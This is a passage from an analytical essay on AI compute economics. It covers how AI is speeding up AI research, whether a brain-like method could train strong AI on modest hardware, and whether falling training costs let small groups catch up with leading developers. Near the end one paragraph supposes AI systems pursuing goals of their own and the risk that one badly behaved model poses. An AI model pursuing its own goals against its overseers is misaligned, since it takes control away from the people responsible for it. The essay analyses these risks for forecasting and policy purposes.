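The transformer is evidence for Davidson's view. It is the main example of a scale-dependent improvement, yet its advantage was already visible in a small training run. The smaller model in the 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, 23 times less than the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ used for the translation system that Sanderson and colleagues compare it with. One H100 could now train that smaller model in under three hours. Researchers needed far larger models to see how much greater the benefit could be. A small group could therefore find the next such design and see that it was good, but might have to leave most of the benefit to someone with more chips.

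### When AI runs the experiments

Finding improvements also takes human work, and AI is taking over much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code output per engineer rose eightfold, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

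Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that, overall, the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

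*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but the evidence for this is mostly in the passages that Anthropic redacted. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

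Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress would mean a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Part of the improvement in models comes from more training compute, so training methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the squaring step gives a labour speed-up nearer three times.

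This arithmetic favours whoever has the most chips. Labour sped up tenfold produces only a two- or threefold gain because experiments hold it back, and a group with few chips can run few experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, a group with a hundredth of a leader's research compute would need

100^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 43 times the labour

to find improvements equally fast. AI labour itself runs on chips, so the group has less of that too. The leaders also have stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do.

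### Research on a single chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI can do research with very little hardware. It used eight problems, such as choosing which web pages to train a small model on, and each attempt had one H100 and 40 hours of chip time. The model under test designed the experiments, had a fixed coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, run them, and interpreted the results. The human baseline for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model.

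Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores with 2.3 times less chip time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before. Improvement in final scores, which don't account for chip time, shows no similar acceleration, so recent models are mainly reaching good results sooner. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an average expert attempt.

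$1 million would buy about 3,500 attempts at $282 each. A small group could never hire experts to make that many, but it could now run a large research programme of small experiments. The fall in cost may matter more to such a group than to a leading developer, which already employs hundreds of researchers. An open-weight model two doublings behind Opus 5.5 would still be about 60% as efficient as the best experts. *TasteVal* included Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 but left them out of its trend because they were not at the frontier.

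*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives an example from outside benchmarks. AI agents, mostly running DeepSeek models, spent a month improving computer models of cells. The campaign cost $7,703, about half of it for 2,020 hours of GPU time. Training language models is a different problem, and people directed the agents, but many people with a salary could afford this budget.

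These systems' findings were less impressive than the small budgets they needed. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined several, a few changed a component, and none introduced one that wasn't already in the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found no inventions either. Compute was not the obstacle, since forty hours on an H100 comes to about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than all the experiments in the original transformer paper used.

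The problems were also more clearly defined than those in real research. When the experimenters hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems that could be chance. The experimenters also supplied every problem, and choosing what to work on may be the harder skill. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

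The leaders will probably pull further ahead in finding new methods, because they have the best models and can test ideas at every scale. A small group with a capable open-weight model can still do a good deal of tuning and recombining of existing methods, and what it finds will at least suit small runs, since it can test only on those. That way, it could rediscover some of what the leaders keep secret. A more original discovery looks unlikely, though the evidence is thin. The human experts in *TasteVal* invented nothing either, but they had only five days.

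## Whether a new kind of AI could run on ordinary hardware

So far the compute needed for AI has fallen mainly through gradual improvements to one kind of system, large neural networks trained mostly on text. A quite different method might need far less. If such a method exists, training costs are high today mostly because nobody has found it, and a single discovery could end the protection those costs give. The main reason to take this possibility seriously is that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts.

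### The brain as a yardstick

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making the estimate. The one he trusts most counts the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between cells, and each carries a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. Reproducing the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 operations:

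(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second) × (1 to 100 FLOP each) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, partly because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain uses little energy.

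These figures are for running a brain, and in machine learning, training takes far more. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. But a brain learns while it runs, so a lifetime of running includes the training. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a hundredth of 10²⁶. The table uses the same chip prices and eight-chip server as before, and shows how much the answer depends on the first number.

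| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Chip rental | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $14,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 10 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $140 million | 1,000 years |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | $1.4 trillion | 10 million years |

The plausible cost therefore ranges from that of a used car to that of a large frontier training run. If the middle estimate is right, compute stopped being the obstacle some time ago. By that estimate, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in 2024 used more than three lifetimes' worth of compute, and V3 was well short of strong AI.

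A computer needs memory as well as operations, as Carlsmith stresses. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation whose synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Even at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 terabytes, as much as 1,250 H100s hold. Nobody knows how many of those synapses an efficient program could do without.

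### "Brain in a box in a basement"

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies what brain-like AI would be like, makes the boldest version of the argument. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects that one consumer gaming GPU, or something like it, will be enough to both train and run AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person.

Byrnes starts from the belief that large language models will never become strong AI, which he states without defending. His test for strong AI is whether it could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He reasons that since people can do this, some algorithm can. He thinks most of that algorithm is in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He says this regularity suggests that the cortex uses one learning algorithm throughout. The design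 also has to fit in the genome, and it had little time to change after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, for which it had not evolved. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but simulations based on them are only toy models. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.

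He guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that would be 2 × 10²² or less, near the bottom of the range in the table. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which comes to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and costs under $7,000.

Byrnes also expects little warning. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting such a system to do anything impressive. Once it does, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and at most two calendar years. In his view,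 tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such a system, and knowing what every large data centre was running would help a government only slightly. In June 2025 he guessed that the new method was 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes gives two reasons why such a method could exist without anyone having found it. Good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and some problems are just hard, like the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize. He expects people to make the discovery, with language models as research aids, like search engines. If AI finds the new learning method instead, it will probably do so at a company with a great many chips, which may keep the method secret.

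### If ideas are the last obstacle

The worry that hardware is plentiful and only the right idea is missing predates today's language models. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular forecast that computers would soon exceed the brain's processing power, that the software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. Critics objected that people could have fast computers and still not know how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right that the program is hard to write, but somebody eventually wrote it.

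Sandberg explained their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little left over to run more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers are stuck, so by the time someone works out how to write the program, computers are far better than it needs. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". The developer can then run many copies at once, or faster or larger ones, and progress may be very sudden. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), pointed out that the first such AI might run at far more than human speed for the same reason.

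Shulman and Sandberg therefore thought that human-level AI would come either early and fairly gradually or late and abruptly. If it came late, years of disappointment would leave most societies unprepared, and whoever made the breakthrough would be tempted to neglect safety to stay ahead.

Progress since 2010 has looked more like the first case, because developers have got better models by spending more on compute. But in doing so they have built up the surplus that the second case requires. On Epoch AI's estimates, the equivalent of 16 million H100s may have been running at the end of 2025. The number of human-speed minds they could run is

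16 million × (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 6 million

If each mind needed 10¹³ FLOP a second, the number of minds would be 640 million, in line with Byrnes's expectation of hundreds of millions. At 10¹⁷, it would be 64,000. None of the three figures accounts for memory.

The surplus would also be available for training. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, so the ten million H100-equivalents outside the five leading developers could carry out more than 30,000 such runs at once. Those chips are in use for other work, but their owners would have strong reason to switch. This is the worst case for premise 4, because the requirement would fall a hundredfold or more in one step and the hardware would already be installed.

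### Where the argument is weak

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so counting only thirty years of a person's life may leave out most of the learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. Its roughly three billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, and only 1–2% of them code for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution therefore more likely supplied the settings and goals of the learning process.

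A short design can still be very hard to find. Evolution tested variations of its design in an enormous number of animals, and researchers may need a long time to find something equally good. This is a reason to expect the discovery to come late or never, but a weaker reason to expect the method to be expensive once it is known, because anyone can copy the result after one search succeeds.

Patel's main subject is how little data people need. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Counting everything a person sees and hears would narrow the gap, but people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent. Larger models do learn more from each token, but there is a limit to this. In the scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, a developer who balances the two well could make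 the model infinitely large and save only

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5-fold

on data, using DeepMind's 2022 exponents. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve altogether.

He is probably right, but needing little data is different from needing little compute. If a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, it uses about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations for each word it takes in. A model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus, uses about 2.7 × 10¹² per training token, nearly 2,000 times fewer. The comparison is loose because brains do much more than process words, but it suggests that people may learn from so little data partly because they do so much computation on it. A method that copied this could make data much less important and still need a lot of chips.

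The history of AI research gives the idea limited support. Gundlach and colleagues found that even the transformer's advantage depended on scale, though a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP is large enough to get most of it. The stronger evidence against the idea is that nobody has matched a current frontier model across its full range of abilities with a thousandth of the compute. Magic's roughly 50-fold saving is among the largest on record, but it was for predicting code, with training data chosen for that task.

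Byrnes reads the same history differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he argues that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He considers the case of nanochat, a small public project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for $73, when the original cost about $43,000 to train. His rough breakdown of the 600-fold saving is

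6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

On his account, researchers quickly get close to the best that a given kind of AI can do, and large gains come from switching to a different kind. He admits that he has no experience training language models and that one case is not strong evidence. Still, his account explains how a very large gain could follow a series of small ones.

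That record can't rule out a method nobody has tried, though it can make one less likely. Suppose someone gave a cheap method a 20% chance of existing ten years ago, and thought that researchers had an even chance of finding it by now if it did. Their failure should lower the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

Both starting numbers are invented. If the chance of finding it by now were lower, the failure to find it would be weaker evidence. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the fact that so many past improvements depended on scale is also weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress.

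Ryan Greenblatt raises a more practical objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that any new method would first work in a weaker, less efficient form, probably on very large clusters. That version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, or 10²⁷ FLOP by the middle estimate, which only a leading developer could afford. Developers would probably also combine the method with language models, making the change more gradual. Greenblatt expects someone to automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

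He also doubts that a simple core leads to quick progress. He says thirty pages would be enough to explain how to build a modern language model, but working out how to do it took many years. In Go, going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human player took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute. If brain-like AI followed the same pattern, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, superintelligence would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

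Byrnes replies that he can't see what would hold the new method back for years while still letting it do impressive things. Researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Greenblatt's account fits the history of AI better, since early versions of most methods have been wasteful. But it implies a delay of only a year or a few years, after which the method would need as little computing power as Byrnes says. Large developers would adopt it too and could run far more copies, which might help with defence but wouldn't stop a small group from training its own.

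The evidence makes it plausible that a method could need around 10²⁴ FLOP, but gives no good way to predict when such a method might be found. Training on a single gaming GPU looks much less likely, because it would require both a low true figure for the brain's computation and a way around the memory problem.

### What would change the odds

The clearest warning would be a model trained from scratch on 10²³ FLOP or less, without distillation, that matched a recent frontier model on a wide range of new tasks. The same result on only one subject would be weaker evidence. Another sign would be a general learning program that picked up unrelated skills as quickly as people do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. According to Dwarkesh Patel, self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of experience.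 A simulation of the cortex that did useful work would also be a sign, since today's simulations do not.

Better neuroscience could lower the odds that a new kind of AI could run on ordinary hardware, for example by showing that a single brain cell does far more computation than Carlsmith assumed. Such an AI would also look much less likely if AI systems spent several years running a million small experiments on new kinds of learning algorithm and found nothing. At the $282 that an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost in *TasteVal*, those experiments would cost $282 million, which a leading developer can afford. Strong AI built from language models would refute Byrnes's starting assumption, but a method that needs less computing power could still exist.

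We could infer little from a few years without notable progress, because on Byrnes's account the method would look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous. Its inventors might publish it as a minor result, with code, before anyone knew what it could lead to.

Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, and a new, far more efficient kind of AI as "almost impossible" to reverse. Governments can find and collect chips, at least in principle, but they can't make thousands of researchers forget a method. Restrictions on research would therefore have to come before the discovery to do much good. Afterwards, governments would have to control the hardware instead. That would include clusters of as few as ten H100s if Byrnes is right about the compute, and even gaming PCs if he is right about the GPU.

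## Whether falling costs close the gap between leaders and followers

A better training method helps large developers as well as small ones. A small company can use it to build last year's best model for less money, while a frontier developer can use it to build a stronger one. Cheaper training therefore brings a given capability to more people, but they may still be as far behind the leaders as before.

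### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions, from money to compute and from compute to performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, and f_h gives the compute it buys at current chip prices. The function f_a gives the performance p a developer can get from that compute with current methods. Cheaper chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a, so the same investment gives better performance each year.

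The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. A fixed investment also achieves higher performance over time, which is the performance effect. Both follow from the same change in the curve relating investment to performance, so any saving that everyone can use produces both.

OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. At that price, a developer with $460,000 could train a model like GPT-3 (the access effect), and one that still had $4.6 million could train with ten times the effective compute (the performance effect). This is one company's claim about one model, but it implies that costs fell about 3.2-fold a year from better chips and methods together, which is slower than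 most estimates for methods alone.

A higher rate is useful for seeing how a capability spreads. The central estimate for general ability is that methods improve 6-fold a year. If they do, and chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a dollar buys about 8 times as much effective compute as the year before. Suppose a dangerous capability would cost $1.1 billion to train today, and three actors each have a fixed budget for one run.

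| Actor | Budget | Reaches the capability after | Developer's effective compute by then, as a multiple of what the capability needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $140 million | 1 year | 1 |
| Small company | $1.4 million | 3.2 years | 100 |
| Individual | $14,000 | 5.4 years | 10,000 |

A hundredfold difference in budget puts each follower ln(100) ÷ ln(8), or about 2.2 years, behind. If methods improved only 3-fold a year, the lag would be 3.2 years. By the time the individual has the capability, the developer has moved on to stronger models, which may have other dangerous capabilities that nobody else can reproduce yet.

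The developer's head start may be less useful than the table suggests. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers can miss dangerous capabilities in their own models, and that some of these capabilities may become apparent only once many people are using the models. If the developer took a year to notice this capability, it would have 1.2 years left before the small company caught up, not 2.2.

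### What makes the lead shrink or grow

Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a bigger model. A voice-controlled device that only needs to recognise twenty commands doesn't benefit from a larger vocabulary. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect does little for them, while the access effect continues to help others reach the same level.

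Leaders have an advantage when a skill improves sharply past some threshold of compute. Language models got much better at adding three-digit numbers with only a modest increase in compute, and a dangerous skill could appear in the same way. For a while, only the largest spenders would have it, even if their models were just slightly better overall.

The table is also based on constant budgets, but leaders have been raising theirs quickly. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about 22 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier, or 2.8 times more each year. An individual with $14,000 can't increase spending at that rate. Leaders also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. Companies that design their own chips, such as Google, probably pay less for compute than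 their customers do.

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the idea, so the model can't show whether growing budgets outweigh diminishing returns. That depends on how quickly performance rises with compute.

### Models on a fixed budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, filled in the curves with a scaling law. They compared a leader, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" model, meaning one trained on a budget that never grows. Both benefit from better methods and cheaper chips. The difference between their losses is

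loss gap = A × [(sᵗ × C₀)^−α − ((s × g)ᵗ × C₀)^−α]

C₀ is the compute the leader and the follower each had when their budgets were equal, and t is the number of years since then. Shared progress multiplies the effective compute of both by s each year, and the leader's growing budget multiplies the leader's by a further g. A and α come from the scaling law. The part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove is the same for both, so it cancels out.

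The gap starts at zero and grows as the leader spends more. But the leader also gets closer to the lowest possible loss, where extra compute achieves very little, while shared progress keeps improving the follower's model. The gap therefore reaches a peak and then shrinks. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(s × g) ÷ ln(s)] ÷ (α × ln(g))

DeepMind's 2022 exponents for model size and data combine to give α = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154. With shared progress of 8-fold a year and spending growth of 3-fold, the peak comes after

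ln[ln(24) ÷ ln(8)] ÷ (0.154 × ln(3)) ≈ 2.5 years

| Years since budgets were equal | Leader's budget ÷ follower's | Loss gap, as a share of its peak | Leader's task length ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 74% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 21% | 5.4 |

By year 10 the leader spends 59,000 times as much as the follower, yet the gap in loss is only about a fifth of its peak. The last column instead compares the same two models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and on that measure the leader's advantage keeps growing.

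The starting point is the last year in which the follower's budget was enough to train a leading model. For a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, roughly what GPT-2 cost, that was 2019. Using the eight-chip server for a year costs a thousandth as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. If spending on leading models triples each year, a thousandfold difference takes 6.3 years to build up, and by then the loss gap would have fallen to a little over half its peak.

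A small loss gap can still be easy to detect. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, says that users will find it harder and harder to tell the two kinds of model apart. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, an ideal judge, who can see the probability that each model gave to every token, needs about 2.65 ÷ (loss gap) tokens to pick the better model with 95% confidence. For a follower with $1,000, the gap in the worked case would be about 0.13 at its peak and 0.028 in year 10, using natural logarithms. The judge would need about 20 tokens at the peak and 94 in year 10, still only a short paragraph. A person who sees only the models' answers would need much more text.

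### Why the choice of measure matters

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked which other measures behave like loss. They considered any measure that changes smoothly and never gets worse with more compute. They call a measure meek if the gap between the leader's model and the follower's eventually shrinks to nothing, however much faster the leader's compute grows, and mighty if the gap doesn't.

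Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, is provably meek. Both models' scores keep rising towards the same limit, so the follower also gets arbitrarily close to it, but later than the leader.

For measures with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the double logarithm of compute (the logarithm of its logarithm). The proof also assumes that the growth is reasonably regular. The double logarithm rises very slowly. In base ten, it is 1 for 10¹⁰ FLOP and only 2 for 10¹⁰⁰ FLOP, which is far more computation than anyone will ever perform.

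The reason for this odd dividing line is easiest to see in the worked case. Since 24 is about 8 to the power 1.53, the leader's total growth in effective compute is always the follower's total growth raised to the power 1.53. Taking one logarithm turns that power into multiplication, and taking another turns the multiplication into addition:

log log(C^1.53) = log log C + log 1.53

The leader therefore stays ahead by a fixed amount on a measure that grows exactly as fast as the double logarithm. The lead disappears if the measure grows more slowly and keeps widening if it grows faster. All the unbounded measures of training that Fogelson and colleagues review grow faster.

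The same skill often has one measure of each kind. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model that fails at any step fails at the whole task. If the chance of error at each step is ε, the longest task that the model completes half the time has about

n ≈ ln(2) ÷ ε steps

If a follower makes an error in 1% of steps and a leader in 0.1%, the follower completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and the leader 99%. Some years later both have cut their error rates tenfold, so the follower succeeds 99% of the time and the leader 99.9%. The gap in success rates has fallen from nearly nine percentage points to less than one. But the length of task each can complete half the time has grown tenfold, from about 70 steps to 700 for the follower and from about 700 to 7,000 for the leader. The leader can still complete tasks ten times as long, and its lead has grown from about 630 steps to 6,300.

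In the worked case, the leader's errors also fall faster than the follower's, so the ratio between the lengths of tasks they can do grows too. If both models could do one-hour tasks when their budgets were equal, ten years later the follower could do tasks of about 25 hours and the leader tasks of about 134 hours. This assumes that errors fall in proportion to the part of the loss that training can remove. With a compute exponent of 0.154, halving the errors takes about 90 times as much compute.

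A programmer who checks an AI's work every hour cares about its success rate on one-hour tasks, and will soon hardly notice which model is doing them. But a company that wants to hand over a month-long project has good reason to pay for the leader's model.

### Danger at a fixed level and danger relative to a defender

Some harms need only a certain level of skill. Fogelson and colleagues give examples such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do such a task reliably, a stronger model adds little. Followers on a fixed budget will reach that level as long as shared progress continues.

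Followers may take longer and longer to match the leader's capabilities. In the worked example, the follower needs about 1.5 years to achieve what the leader achieves in one. The follower reaches the leader's year 2 capabilities about a year late, but its year 10 capabilities more than five years late. This wait grows even while the gap in loss shrinks, because near the lowest possible loss it takes a great deal of progress to close a small difference. The wait is more useful than the loss gap to a government preparing for a particular danger.

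Other harms depend on beating an opponent who is also improving. In games such as Hex and Connect Four, a program's playing strength rises as a power of its training compute, and its chance of winning is

chance of winning = own strength ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength)

Suppose, for illustration, that breaking into computer systems works the same way and that strength rises with the square root of effective compute. An attacker with a fixed budget starts level with three defenders. The first never updates its system, the second has the same fixed budget as the attacker, and the third raises its spending as fast as the leader does.

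| Defender | Attacker's success rate at the start | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| Fixed budget | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Growing budget | 50% | 25% | 6% |

The attacker improves at the same speed in all three rows. The same model could therefore be very dangerous to a hospital with old software but not much use against a bank that can afford the best defences. Similarly, in chess, an ordinary phone can already beat any human champion, since people aren't getting much better at the game, but it would lose to a stronger program on a large computer.

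Even a low success rate may be too high if an attacker can try many times. An attacker with a 6% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts. That matters a great deal if one success can shut down a power grid, though little if each success only steals a password. Real attempts are not independent, however, because a defender who spots one attack can prepare for the next. Leaders can also run many more copies of their models than an attacker can, even where both have reached the same performance ceiling.

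In biology, defence and attack are different tasks, so a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A vaccine also has to go through trials and manufacture, which take time however good the model is. Help with making a biological weapon looks much more like a danger that begins once models reach a fixed level of capability than like a contest between attacker and defender. Hacking is a mixture of the two. Many attacks need only a known flaw and a victim who hasn't fixed it, but breaking into a well-defended network is a contest.

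Some people worry less about misuse than about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They care most about how the many models trained by followers would behave. Every additional developer adds risk if one badly behaved model could cause a catastrophe, but having many well-behaved models could be safer than depending on a few if they can hold the others in check. The mathematics of catching up doesn't show which view is right.

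### How far the assumptions hold

The worked case depends on several numbers that nobody knows well. The table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the worked case | Loss gap peaks after | Loss gap in year 10, as a share of its peak | Follower's wait for what the leader reaches in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 21% | 2.6 years |
| Exponent of 0.05, as in the 2020 scaling law | 7.7 years | 97% | 2.6 years |
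| Shared progress of 2.7-fold a year | 4.4 years | 66% | 5.5 years |
| Only 3-fold of the 8-fold progress reaches followers | 3.3 years | 47% | 9.5 years |
| Leader's spending stops growing after year 5 | 2.5 years | 15% | 2.6 years |

The exponent strongly affects when the loss gap closes but does not affect the wait. Slower progress among followers affects both, and it is the change with the most evidence.

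The 2.7-fold figure comes from an experiment with small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100, six years of better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, and six years of better data made it 12 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Cheaper chips would bring the yearly gain to about 2.7-fold.

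This estimate is probably too low for a group with an eight-chip server, which can run far larger experiments and use methods that don't help at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also left out post-training, and its tests were easy and gave noisy results. But it measured only public methods, whereas most estimates of yearly progress include methods the leaders kept secret. Methods that help only in large runs affect the formula in the same way as faster growth in the leader's spending.

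Leaders say little about their progress. Kaplan writes that developers rarely share loss data, and Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's because it would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. If even the results are sensitive, the methods behind them are likely to spread slowly.

Improvements don't always reach other leading developers quickly either. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't speed up in the same way until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year late. METR guesses instead that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. If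 nostalgebraist is right, a company with more than a million chips needed about a year to get the full benefit of an idea that everyone knew about, so it seems unrealistic to expect improvements to reach small groups instantly.

AI assistance could widen the gap between leaders and followers. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that a shortage of compute has not cancelled out the gains from AI labour so far, though it still could. Suppose the leader's methods improved twice as fast, by 6-fold every six months instead of every year, and followers got none of the extra improvement. Each year of the leader's progress would then take the follower 2.4 years instead of 1.5. This is close to the worst case for followers, because some of the extra improvement would leak out, as it usually has.

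The assumption that leaders will keep increasing their spending is the easiest to doubt over a long period. Epoch AI observes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods became much more efficient, because each improvement made large training runs more worthwhile. But spending on computers in general rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 and then fell as a share of the economy, even though computers kept getting better. If the cost of a $140 million training run tripled every year for another ten years, it would reach $8.3 trillion, which nobody could pay unless AI were doing a large part of the world's work.

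If the leader's budget levelled off, the follower's wait would stop growing but wouldn't disappear. If shared progress were 8-fold a year, a leader that permanently spent a thousand times as much as the follower would stay 3.3 years ahead. Fogelson and colleagues also proved that measures keep the same classification if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though the gaps then take longer to close.

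The scaling law may not reliably predict what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues say the two models converge because both are learning to predict the same human text, and there is only so much to learn from it. They are unsure whether the result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on AI-written data, which can acquire skills that no human text contains. Leading developers now rely heavily on both methods, so a follower could match a leader's loss and still be well behind in ability, much as GPT-4o was behind o3.

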